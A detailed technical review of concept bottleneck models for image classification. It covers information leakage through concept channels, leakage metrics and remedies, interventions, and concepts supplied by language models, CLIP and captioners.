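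Missing concepts are another cause of leakage in jointly trained models. The same paper has a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, in which the answer is yes if at least two are true. The researchers gave the model labels for only two of them. These two determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so the highest possible accuracy from these two concepts alone is 75%. (The paper gives about 83%, but its own network trained on the true values of the two concepts reached 75%.) The jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90% because each of its two channels also carried information about the unlabeled third concept.

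### Whether a concept predictor looks at the right part of the image

A channel for "wing pattern" should depend on the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues checked this in the bird models using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a given output. They chose training photographs for which the models had predicted the concepts correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of three saliency methods marked the leg, and the maps for "bill shape" also marked areas other than the bill.

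This happened with both independent and joint training, so training on the task labels cannot be the only cause. A likely cause is that each concept label is assigned to a whole species rather than to individual images. When a bird's wings are hidden, the most reliable way to predict its "black wings" label is to recognise the species from the parts that are visible. A channel that learns to do this will tend to carry information about the species, whatever its name.

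The evidence is a few example photographs, and Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. A more direct test would be to cover or recolour the wing and measure how much the "wing" value changes. Koh and colleagues come close to this with their pasted backgrounds, where the higher concept error means that the concept predictors depended partly on pixels outside the bird.

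For street scenes, a high AUiC shows only that channels are active in the right areas. A "car wheel" channel can be active exactly on the wheels and still depend on the doors and roof, because features deep in a network combine information from a wide area and, after the pyramid module, from the whole image. The attribute maps of Marcos and colleagues are even less constrained. Their labels recorded only whether an image contains an attribute, so training did not require the high values on the "ocean" map to lie on the ocean.

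### Putting a number on leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. In the three-concept task, the gain is more than 15 points (over 90% compared with 75%). The measure misses leakage in a model that is less accurate than that predictor. With all ten concepts, the joint x-ray model had an error of 0.42, while prediction from the true labels had an error of 0.16. A similar comparison of errors would therefore find no leakage, although the one-concept test shows substantial leakage.

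*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) partly avoids this problem by starting with the concepts least related to the answer. It trains one simple classifier on the true values of these concepts and another on the predicted values, then compares their F1 scores, repeating the comparison as it adds more concepts. The scores differ if, for example, the true "young" label barely helps predict whether someone is male but the predicted "young" score helps more. In the paper's example, a model's "young" score encodes the name of a basketball team.

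*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) proposes a measure based on information theory, and *Measuring What Matters* applies two such measures to four architectures. The first compares how much information the predicted and true concepts give about the answer, and the second compares how much information concepts give about each other. On the first measure, an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, ProbCBM 0.108, and ECBM 0.002. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A leakage score near zero can therefore mean either that the concepts carry no extra information or that the model barely uses them. These figures come from a single training run.

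*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* measures leakage with properties that the researchers deliberately left off the concept list. They train one classifier to predict such a property from the true concepts and another that also receives the bottleneck values. The score is the share of uncertainty about the property that adding the bottleneck values removes. On MPI3D, a set of pictures of simple objects, the score was 28.1% for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 35.0% for a network with no concept training. The bottleneck also kept information that was useless for the task, with a score of 7.4%, compared with 11.3% for the network with no concept training.

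The paper attributes this to the concept loss, which rewards a channel for making its concept predictable but doesn't penalise it for carrying other information. In principle, one channel could encode the entire image and still have a perfect concept score.

On the bird photographs, the bottleneck and the ordinary network each removed only 3.8% of the uncertainty about the attributes left off the list. This may be partly because the listed attributes already largely determine the others, leaving little uncertainty to remove.

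### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy is to pass on only hard values, 0 or 1. In the example of the bus and the car, 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1, and the difference disappears. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested this on the bird photographs. The downstream part learns from the true zeros and ones. For a new image, the model draws 200 sets of hard values from the predicted probabilities and averages the resulting answers. A score of 0.6 still yields "wheel" in only 60% of the draws, but the downstream part could not learn a code based on such scores because it never saw them in training.

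Drawing each concept separately can produce impossible combinations. If "fur" and "scales" each have a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the draws will have both and a quarter neither. Havasi and colleagues therefore also built an autoregressive version, which predicts each concept using the values of those before it.

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
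| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ = 0.01, the soft model identified 82.1% of the birds but got all the concepts right for almost none of them. Species accuracy was 3.2 points lower with hard values than with the best soft model, and the autoregressive version narrowed the gap to 1.0 point. Judging by the training times in the paper, the autoregressive version needed about five times as much computation as a soft model. Correcting concepts improved the hard models and the independent soft model but made the jointly and sequentially trained soft models worse.

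The comparison is not entirely fair to the soft models, because their downstream part was linear while the hard models had a hidden layer. Leakage also can't explain why the hard model got all the concepts right more often than the independent soft one (68.0% compared with 48.1%), since both learn the concepts from the concept labels alone. The hard model trained on the birds for 150 passes and the soft one for 60, which may account for much of the difference. On hospital records, the two had the same concept accuracy.

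These birds had a complete concept list. When concepts are missing, hard values remove the leaked information without replacing it, so accuracy can fall much further. Havasi and colleagues therefore added unnamed concepts, up to 100 for the birds, which the model learns from the task labels. This brought the hard model up to the accuracy of the soft joint one. They also propose a completeness score,

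C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

the share of the available information about the answer y that the named concepts c provide, where x is the image. If the concepts give 1.5 bits and the concepts and image together give 2, the score is 0.75. A low score is a sign that the list lacks important concepts.

In the three-concept task, the added unnamed channel did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the two named channels continued to leak. The named concepts there were soft, and the task loss could reshape them. Havasi and colleagues instead train the named concepts only on their own labels and pass them on as zeros and ones, so the extra information has to go through the unnamed concepts. A person can see how much the model depends on this side channel, but may not be able to tell what it represents.

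*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* keeps real-valued concepts but adds a penalty and random noise. The penalty pushes a concept's channel towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so if buses score 2.9 on "wheel" and cars 3.1, the difference is nearly useless for telling them apart. The table shows how a stronger penalty affects leakage and the model's accuracy in naming the object's shape or the bird's species.

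| Penalty | Objects: leakage | Objects: accuracy | Birds: leakage | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Light | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The penalty lowers accuracy less when the named concepts reveal more about the answer. On the birds, even the strong penalty lowered accuracy by only 4.1 points. On the objects, the concepts contain little information about shape, so most of the unpenalised model's 99.9% accuracy must have come from leakage. The researchers argue that such a drop should not count against the method because it shows what the concepts can explain, though a developer who needs the right answer may disagree.

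A leakage score can also miss a great deal of leakage. On Shapes3D, another collection of simple objects, the light penalty reduced measured leakage from 18.1% to 2.5%, yet the model still classified every shape correctly. With the strong penalty, accuracy was about 30%. The score covered only the colours of the floor and wall, so information about the shape could pass through unmeasured.

Other remedies change how the model estimates its concept probabilities. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues report in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* that Monte Carlo dropout produces soft values free of leaked information. This method averages predictions made with different parts of the network randomly switched off.

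### The case for harmless leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga objects to treating all leakage as a fault. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model without leakage cannot use anything missing from its list. With only 22 concepts for the bird photographs, an independently trained bottleneck named the species correctly 47.6% of the time, while a model with the same concepts and 500 unnamed channels reached 73.3%. The two models predicted the named concepts about equally well, and corrections helped the second model too.

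The second model responded to corrections because its training loss had an extra term. For each image, this term penalises errors in the answer the model gives when all the predicted concepts are replaced with their true values. This trains the downstream part to get information about each concept from the channel named after it. Without the term, corrections hardly helped large models of this kind.

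Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model with the extra term shared 4.3 of the five with the model trained independently on the 22 concepts. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.5. Without the extra term, the leaky model shared 2.0 with the independent model. So with the extra term, the leaky model seems to use the named concepts much as a non-leaky model does, although the comparison leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights on unnamed channels.

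In Espinosa Zarlenga's terms, leakage is benign if the unnamed part contains the task information that the concepts lack (sufficiency) and the information about each named concept is in the value that a person would edit (localisation).

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that these conditions do not make corrections safe. In an invented example, a knee's true bone-spur score and true grade are both 2. The model predicts a score of 1, but an unnamed channel adds the missing 1, so the predicted grade is correct. If a radiologist corrects the score to 2, the channel still adds 1, and the predicted grade becomes 3, which is wrong.

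Their theorem covers a concept predictor that is wrong with any probability below one half. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, localisation can hold exactly and sufficiency can fail by only 0.08 bits, yet correcting the concept can increase the expected squared error by any amount. The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that the two conditions cannot guarantee useful corrections, because whether a correction helps also depends on the downstream part.

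Verghese and colleagues' point about partial corrections matters more in practice, because users will usually correct only a few concepts, and the extra loss term tests the model only with all of them corrected. Suppose a grade is the sum of two concept scores, one predicted 1 too low and the other 1 too high. The errors cancel, so correcting only one score makes the grade wrong, and correcting both makes it right again. Verghese and colleagues add a penalty for any single correction that increases the error. They report that this penalty and the extra loss term together greatly reduce harm from partial corrections and preserve accuracy.

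A well-trained model with leakage can be the better choice for someone who wants accuracy and some control over the result. But if the concepts are supposed to account for the whole answer, as the definition of a semantic bottleneck requires, unnamed channels defeat that purpose even when corrections work.

### Signs of leakage in the earlier designs

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* lists the systems by Bucher et al. and Losch et al. among the models that learn predefined concepts, but does not test either. The case for leakage in these two systems is an inference from their published results.

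Losch and colleagues froze their concept detectors before retraining the later layers, but the digit experiment shows that freezing does not prevent leakage. Their network also had more task information that could leak, because its detectors compute weighted sums of features from a network already trained on the street classes. In the digit experiment, the upstream part had never been trained on odd and even numbers.

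The paper explains the success of 86 irrelevant concepts by saying that a set this large is "over complete". That could explain why adding more relevant concepts no longer helps, but not why irrelevant ones help in the first place. If a concept is absent from nearly every street photograph, its true value is almost always 0, like "is a four" in a collection without fours, so its detector's score must be useful for some other reason. Leakage therefore fits this result better, although some of the randomly drawn concepts may occur in streets.

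The drop in mIoU with softmax is more ambiguous. It would be expected if the later layers used leaked information, but softmax also removes legitimate information. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so it cannot indicate that every concept is absent, and most parts may be absent at an ordinary road pixel. A better test would convert each score to 0 or 1 separately and retrain the later layers. Little change in mIoU would mean the network does not need leakage to do well, while a sharp fall would mean the exact scores had carried information beyond the named concepts.

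Some leakage could have remained despite the low mIoU with softmax. In a synthetic example from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, the true concepts allowed 74.5% accuracy, while raw concept scores gave 95.9%. Using a sigmoid to squeeze the scores between 0 and 1 lowered accuracy to 89.5%, still far more than the true concepts allowed.

The unsupervised layers of Losch and colleagues output one-hot codes, so small differences between scores cannot carry extra information, but the codes themselves can still carry a lot. The 100 codes of the 2 × 10 layer can hold up to 6.6 bits per location, while naming one of the 19 classes takes only 4.2. The layer after the pyramid has about 6,500 locations, so its limit is over 40,000 bits per image. The channels have no intended meaning during training, so leakage in the strict sense begins only when someone names them. If a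 channel named "road" also marks car parks, the later layers may use that information without a reader knowing.

Leakage may account for part of the gain from joint training in the 2019 scenicness model of Marcos and colleagues. Scenicness is a single number, like the knee grade, so even one attribute map could encode it. The one-concept test would be easy to repeat with this model. If a version with only "glass" still ranked landscapes nearly as well as one with all 33 attributes, its "glass" map would have to encode much more than the presence of glass.

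Bucher and colleagues' system passes on words, which are also discrete, but its question generator takes the image as input, and the last stage of its training used only the task loss. The generator could therefore learn to signal a label through its choice of wording. For example, it could ask "is there a ball?" for indoor scenes and "can you see a ball?" for outdoor ones, although the two questions mean the same to a reader. One such choice in each of a dialogue's ten questions would give 10 bits. If the ten questions are all different, their order could add almost 22 more, since there are about 3.6 million possible orders.

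There is little sign that the system relied heavily on such a code. Its questions moved towards sensible topics, and text alone still did worse than image features in classification. A generator that could freely signal the labels should have done better. Adapting the questions and answers to the task also improved retrieval, but this gain is harder to interpret because it could come from more informative questions, more accurate answers or hidden signals.

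To help separate these explanations, someone could reword every question without changing its meaning, keep the answers, and rerun the text encoder and classifier. As a control, they could reword human-written dialogues in the same way, since unfamiliar phrasing may itself lower accuracy. A clearly larger drop in accuracy for the generated dialogues would suggest that their original wording carried label information that a reader could not see.

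## Concepts supplied by language models and captioners instead of annotators

Earlier designs that named their concepts in advance needed people to label examples, and a new task often required new labels. From 2023 on, several groups used a language model to propose the concepts and other pretrained models to detect them. This removes the need for annotators, but someone still has to check whether a channel named "four wheels" responds to wheels.

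### A list from GPT-3, scored by CLIP

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) converted trained image networks into concept bottleneck models without concept labels. For each class, they first asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For "scuba diver", GPT-3 listed "a wet suit" and "a diving tank" among the features. A program then deleted phrases of more than 30 characters, near-duplicates, and phrases too close to a class name, which would have let the model explain "cat" with "a cat".

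The next step uses CLIP, an image-text model with one encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a phrase. Training on captioned pictures makes the lists similar when the image and phrase match. The dot product of the two lists therefore estimates how well any phrase fits any image, even if that phrase wasn't in the training data.

Oikarinen and colleagues computed this score for every training image and every concept. They then fitted a linear layer on top of the frozen image network, with one channel per concept, so that each channel's values across the training images followed the CLIP scores for its phrase. If q is the list of a channel's values and p the list of CLIP scores, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, training maximises

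sim(q, p) = q³ · p³ / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖),

where the cube applies to each entry. An image two standard deviations above the mean enters with a value of 8 and one at half a standard deviation with 0.125, so the first has 64 times the value of the second instead of four times. The fit therefore depends mostly on images with extreme scores.

Finally, they trained a linear layer to predict the class from the concept values, with a penalty that left only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. A person can see from these weights which concepts count toward "orange" and which toward "lemon".

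Two more filters depend on CLIP. One removes concepts with low CLIP scores on all the training images, and the other removes channels whose activations track their CLIP scores poorly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, all the filters together cut 177 phrases to 142. Dropping "4 wheels" was sensible, since "four wheels" was already on the list. But the filter for low-scoring concepts also dropped "legs", even though the classes include cats, deer and horses. Oikarinen and colleagues mention that CLIP gives lower scores on such low-resolution pictures.

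The table gives accuracy in per cent. Places365 is a collection of scene types.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.8 | 70.1 | 76.7 | 48.6 | 76.1 |
| Ordinary network, sparse final layer | 83.0 | 58.3 | 76.0 | 38.5 | 74.4 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 86.4 | 65.1 | 74.3 | 43.7 | 72.0 |

The loss in accuracy was small for a first bottleneck on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For the birds, however, the underlying network had already learned to classify the same 200 species. The design also has the purely linear form that Tapli and colleagues criticised. On ImageNet, the bottleneck maps 2,048 features to 4,505 concepts, so it can preserve all the information in the features, whatever the channels are called. Only the sparse final layer limits how much of this information the model can use.

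Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the concepts are right. Without any filters, the CIFAR-10 model gave its largest weights for "automobile" to "cars", "car" and "a car", yet it scored 86.6%, compared with 86.3% with all the filters. Accuracy drops noticeably only when the concept list is very bad. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with ConceptNet, a database of common knowledge that has nothing on birds like the groove-billed ani, accuracy on the birds dropped to 2.2%.

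### Who checks the concepts

For each of the 4,505 ImageNet channels, Oikarinen and colleagues showed three online workers the ten images with the highest values and asked them to rate whether the concept name described the images. The workers agreed that the name fit in 76.4% of cases, compared with 65.2% for channels of the ordinary network, which an automatic method had named. Four of the researchers repeated part of the test without knowing which model a channel came from. They were stricter than the workers but also preferred the bottleneck.

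At five cents per rating, the 13,515 ratings would have cost about $680. Labelling all the concepts on more than a million training images would have taken over 4.5 billion labels, so checking is far cheaper than annotating. But a developer learns much less from it. A "wheel" channel passes if its ten highest values are on pictures of wheels, even if it misses half of all wheels. The concept layer was also fitted mainly to extreme scores, while the final layer uses the values in between too.

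A stricter check compares machine labels with human labels image by image. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* does this for three models, using concept lists written by people so that only the labels differ. The models are CLIP, Grounding DINO, which looks for image regions that match a phrase, and LLaVA, which answers questions about images. The table gives precision and recall in per cent.

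| Labels from | Simple 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

No model was reliable everywhere. The poor results on plain coloured shapes are surprising, and the researchers suspect that computer-generated pictures differ too much from the models' training images. A developer with a new kind of image must label some images by hand to find out whether the model's labels will be as good as Grounding DINO's on birds or as bad as LLaVA's on shapes.

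A model can classify images accurately even when its concept labels are wrong. On the shapes, the label-free method had an F1 score of 0.96 on the final task, close to the 0.99 of a bottleneck trained on human labels. But its concepts had an AUC of 0.31, compared with 0.99 for those trained on human labels. AUC is the probability that an image with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A value of 0.31 is odd and may partly reflect how the test was set up, but the gap is too large to ignore. On the birds, a model trained on Grounding DINO's labels had much better concepts than the label-free one (0.79 against 0.25) but a lower score for naming species (0.60 against 0.68).

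The human labels used as a reference have their own problems. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) trained classifiers on the attributes that workers had marked for each bird photograph, and these classifiers named only about 37% of the birds correctly. If a model uses the same attribute list and does far better, either it gets information from elsewhere or the workers missed much of what is visible. Both are likely, since the workers were not bird experts.

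The concept lists can also reduce accuracy. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), lists from a language model gave accuracies 2.3 to 2.9 points below those from a general list that was not written for the task. The paper attributes this to spurious and hallucinated associations. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) uses "minimal annotations" to refine bottlenecks that learned from image-text models. For medical images, Oikarinen and colleagues themselves recommend the older methods wherever concept labels exist, because CLIP may lack sufficient knowledge of the field.

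### Concepts without names

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, used no list at all. Their model, BotCL, learns its concepts from the class labels. Each concept is a prototype, a learned list of numbers that the model compares with the image features at every location. The result is a map a that is high where the concept appears. BotCL turns each map into one value and computes the class scores y from these values alone:

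t = tanh(Σₚ a(p)) and y = Wt.

The index p runs over the locations, and W holds the weights of a linear layer. Class labels alone would not make the concepts readable, so Wang and colleagues added further losses. These train the model to give images of the same class similar concept values, find each concept in regions that look alike, and keep different concepts distinct. Another loss pushes the concept values towards 0 or 1.

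With 50 concepts, BotCL named 74.0% of the birds correctly, compared with 73.1% for the ordinary network. On the first 200 classes of ImageNet, it scored 79.5%, compared with 78.6% for the ordinary network. It did worse with more classes. The number of concepts needs tuning for each dataset, because too few reduce accuracy and too many can make training fail.

Somebody has to name the concepts afterwards, as with the unsupervised layers of Losch and colleagues. To test whether people can do this, Wang and colleagues showed them the marked regions of bird photographs with a list of phrases. People found a fitting phrase 87% of the time, compared with 95% for regions the researchers had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. Two people picked the same phrase in 53% of cases, not far below the 60% for hand-marked regions.

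These ratings show that the regions look consistent, but a concept's name can still be too narrow. In artificial images where Wang and colleagues knew which shapes mattered, several of BotCL's concepts covered more than one shape. BotCL scored 0.74 out of 1 for purity, while simple clustering of the features scored 0.98 but was much less accurate at the task (74.7% against 99.8%). Pushing the concept values harder towards 0 and 1 also made BotCL less accurate. Wang and colleagues explain that, besides presence, the values encode details such as how much of the image a concept covers, which a reader who sees only "present" would miss.

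*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) finds candidate concepts in a network's own features, names them, labels some of the images with these names, and then trains a sequential bottleneck on the labels. The paper advises against using the discovered units directly as the bottleneck when interpretability is the main goal, because it is hard to validate what such units represent.

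### A classifier that reads only captions

*Caption Bottleneck Models*, from July 2026, drops the concept list and returns to sentences. Its model, CaBM, captions images with an unmodified Qwen3-VL, a multimodal model that generates text from images and text. The researchers wrote one prompt for each dataset with the help of a language model. The prompt lists what to describe, such as colours, shapes, textures, parts and their arrangement, and discourages naming the object. Qwen3-VL produces five captions per image at increasing levels of randomness, so that they differ in wording and detail. For ImageNet, the researchers used a larger version and only three captions.

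A program then replaces every class name and broader group name with a neutral phrase. In an invented example, "the cardinal has a red crest and a black face" becomes "the object has a red crest and a black face". RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, turns each censored caption into a list of numbers, from which a linear layer computes a score for each class. The model averages each class's scores over the captions. If four captions give "cardinal" a score of 3 and a fifth, poor caption gives it −2, the average is still 2.

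The researchers trained only RoBERTa and the linear layer, using cross-entropy loss on the class labels. They put all the captions of an image in either the training set or the validation set, because captions of training images would have made validation too easy. They also dropped random words during training so that the classifier would depend less on any single word.

The table compares percentage accuracy with earlier models, using results collected in the paper. PS-CBM and HybridCBM use concept lists, and HybridCBM adds learned concepts to its list. XBM generates a text explanation, but its classifier also receives the image features.

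| Model | Classifier receives | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Food | Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | concept scores | 87.3 | 68.8 | 58.6 | 77.7 | 94.4 | 67.5 |
| PS-CBM | concept scores | 89.8 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 83.0 | 97.9 | 74.0 |
| HybridCBM | concept scores | 97.9 | 86.2 | 84.3 | 92.6 | 99.2 | 83.7 |
| XBM | text and image | – | – | 81.0 | – | – | 67.8 |
| CaBM | text | 96.4 | 81.1 | 76.9 | 93.7 | 84.2 | 73.9 |

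CaBM did best on food and worst on flowers, perhaps because the ingredients that distinguish many dishes are easier to name than the shapes that distinguish many flowers. Naming 77% of the birds from text without bird names is impressive. But the models in the table use different image networks, which greatly affects accuracy. The label-free method scored 58.6% on birds in the table but 74.3% in its own paper, where the network had already been trained on the species. The table also has no ordinary classifier that uses Qwen3-VL's image features, so it can't show how much accuracy CaBM loses by turning the image into words.

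The researchers call the design free of leakage by construction. They have a good argument for part of this claim, because the captioner is never trained on the class labels, so its training does not push it to develop a code for them. But freezing the upstream part did not prevent leakage in the digit experiment described earlier, and a captioner trained on much of the internet has probably learned to recognise many of the classes. If it recognises a flamingo standing in deep water, for example, it may mention "long pink legs" that the photograph does not show, and this false detail reveals the class even after the program deletes the word "flamingo".

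Finding out how often this happens would require people to compare captions with photographs. The paper has only a small check of this kind, in which the researchers marked by hand which concepts fitted a few example birds. Most of CaBM's phrases fitted, while some from other models did not fit the bird or described something that could not be visible, such as where a species breeds.

### What the tests of CaBM measure

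Since RoBERTa is as hard to interpret as the LSTM of 2018, the researchers extract concepts from it after training. They delete a phrase from a caption and measure how far the score of the correct class falls:

Δ = max(0, score with the phrase − score without it).

If deleting "red crest" lowers the score for "cardinal" from 5.0 to 3.8, the phrase gets a value of 1.2. The method then groups similar phrases within each class, sums the values in each group and ranks the groups. The captions are a bottleneck, but this ranking is a post-hoc interpretation of the classifier. Two interchangeable phrases may both get low values, because deleting one leaves the other.

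On the birds, GPT-3.5 classified 92% of the extracted phrases as associated with their class, compared with 86% for VLG-CBM, which learns from Grounding DINO's labels, and 46% for HybridCBM. These ratings concern the class in general, so "long pink legs" would pass for flamingos whether or not any photograph shows them. Another measure, purity, is higher for concepts that are closer to the class name in CLIP's text encoder. But Oikarinen and colleagues had deleted concepts that were too close to the class name, because such concepts explain little.

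Replacing VLG-CBM's own concept list with the phrases from CaBM raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points on three datasets, with the model limited to five effective concepts. The phrases therefore help distinguish classes, but as with the label-free lists, this does not show that they describe the images accurately.

To test faithfulness, the researchers took the 20 classes with the most errors in each dataset, added the top-ranked phrase of the correct class to every caption, and ran the classifier again.

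| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% |

The paper presents this as human intervention, but a program chose the phrase without anyone looking at the pictures, and it used the correct class, which a real user would not know. The phrase had ranked first because deleting it lowered that class's score, so it is unsurprising that adding it raised the score. The test does show that a single phrase can change the answer, but it often fails to, since 44.5% of these birds remained misclassified even with such a strong hint.

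In a fairer test, people who do not know the class would correct false statements in the captions. A useful control would be to add phrases from wrong classes. If accuracy did not fall, it would be hard to attribute the gains in the table to the meaning of the phrases.

### What better captioners changed since 2018

CaBM and the system of Bucher and colleagues both send only text to the classifier, but they differ in almost everything else:

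| | Bucher and colleagues, 2018 | CaBM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text per image | One sentence and ten questions with answers | Five captions, or three for ImageNet |
| Source of extra detail | A trained question generator | A fixed prompt with a list of attributes |
| Task labels influence the text | Yes, at least the questions | No |
| Class names in the text | Allowed | Removed |
| Text encoder | LSTM | Pretrained RoBERTa, then fine-tuned |
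| Task | Several labels per image; image search | One class per image |
| Baseline with the same image features | Yes | No |
| Test with human-written text | Yes | No |
| Test with users | Yes | No |

Most importantly, the captioner no longer needs training for the task. A modern captioner can follow a list of instructions, so one prompt replaces the 2018 question generator, and the task labels cannot influence the wording. The captioner also needs no new human dialogues, although Qwen3-VL was already trained on a great deal of human text and images.

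Better captions also allow a stricter bottleneck, in which the text cannot include class names. When the 2018 system predicted "tennis racket" from a caption with the word "racquet", the captioner had already recognized the object. Without class names, the text has to contain the reasons for an answer, which makes it a better explanation if the reasons are true.

It is harder to say how much of the accuracy comes from better captions. The 2018 test with human-written text suggests that they matter a great deal, but CaBM also has a much stronger text encoder, and no dataset appears in both papers. Running the new captioner on the 2018 paper's photographs and training both text encoders on those captions could separate the two effects.

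As in 2018, a reader needs the photograph to notice what a caption omits. Fluent captions may even make errors harder to find than in the old system, whose "can't tell" was an obvious failure. The CaBM paper did not repeat the 2018 user study, so it is unclear whether modern captions help people find errors.

### Concept maps without part labels

Because captions do not specify which pixels are metal, as a segmentation network requires, work extending the concept maps of Losch and colleagues has adapted the label-free method to single image regions. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) made 49 copies of every training image, each with a red circle around a different position in a 7 × 7 grid. They scored the copies with CLIP, which tends to focus on what is inside such a circle. They then fitted a linear layer that computes one map per concept, like the detectors of Losch and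 colleagues, but with CLIP scores in place of human part labels.

On ImageNet, their model reached 75.3% accuracy with a sparse final layer, compared with 72.0% for the label-free model without maps and 74.4% for the ordinary network with a sparse final layer. To test the maps, they used them to outline objects in 4,276 ImageNet pictures and compared the outlines with human ones. The mIoU was 58.3%, versus 55.8% for the best of six common heat-map methods.

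*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also outlines ImageNet classes and improves on a baseline with an mIoU of 57.1%. The two papers may have used different test images, so their results do not show which method is better. Neither paper's results are comparable to the 77.4% that Losch and colleagues reached on street scenes. Losch and colleagues trained on human outlines of 19 classes, whereas the models in these two papers had no outlines to learn from and only had to separate an object from its background.

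These scores are also for whole objects. For the outlining test, Benou and Riklin Raviv replaced their concepts with phrases of the form "An image of a goldfish", so the 58.3% does not measure how well the method outlines parts such as fins or wheels. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* tested concepts separately. The baseline that scored 57.1% on classes scored only 46.2% on concepts, and the new method added about 1.5 points. The paper also cautions that accurate outlines alone do not make a concept bottleneck reliable.

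Benou and Riklin Raviv asked 25 people to rate how well 20 channels from their model and 20 from the ordinary network matched their names, and their model's channels got better ratings. They also corrected an error by editing a map. The model had labelled a traffic light "parking meter", and it gave the right label after they raised "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in the region of the lights. A still photograph can't show a change of color, so the channel with the second name must respond to something else, such as the look of traffic lights in general.

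The model pools each map into a single number before it chooses the class, so the same edit in an empty patch of sky would have had the same effect. The maps show where the evidence is, but its position does not affect the answer, whereas it did in the segmentation network of Losch and colleagues.

*CFM* (2026) comes closest to that network because it labels regions using the concepts found in them. It describes each small patch of an image as a weighted sum of learned concept vectors, Σₖ aₖdₖ, and compares the sum with CLIP's text encoding of each possible label. Concept k contributes its activation aₖ times the similarity of dₖ to the label's encoding. For example, if "wheel" has an activation of 0.8 and its vector has a similarity of 0.5 to "car", it contributes 0.4 to that label. A person can therefore list the concepts that contributed to any patch's label, which the non-linear layers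 after the 2019 bottleneck made impossible. As with BotCL, such a list doesn't show whether the concepts' names fit their vectors.

Other recent models tie concepts to regions to classify whole images. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) cuts the image into segments and predicts each segment's concepts. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) takes its concept list from a language model and trains each concept to depend on the relevant region. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) assigns every bird attribute to a body part, but keeps the attribute list that people made for the bird photographs.

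Maps let us check a concept by its location. The audit of the bird models, for example, tests whether a concept's score peaks on the part of the bird a person would look at. This catches a "leg colour" channel that responds to the head, which a list of scores would not reveal. But the test requires someone to mark where the legs are first, so it doesn't work for concepts with no location in the image, such as "the ability to change color".
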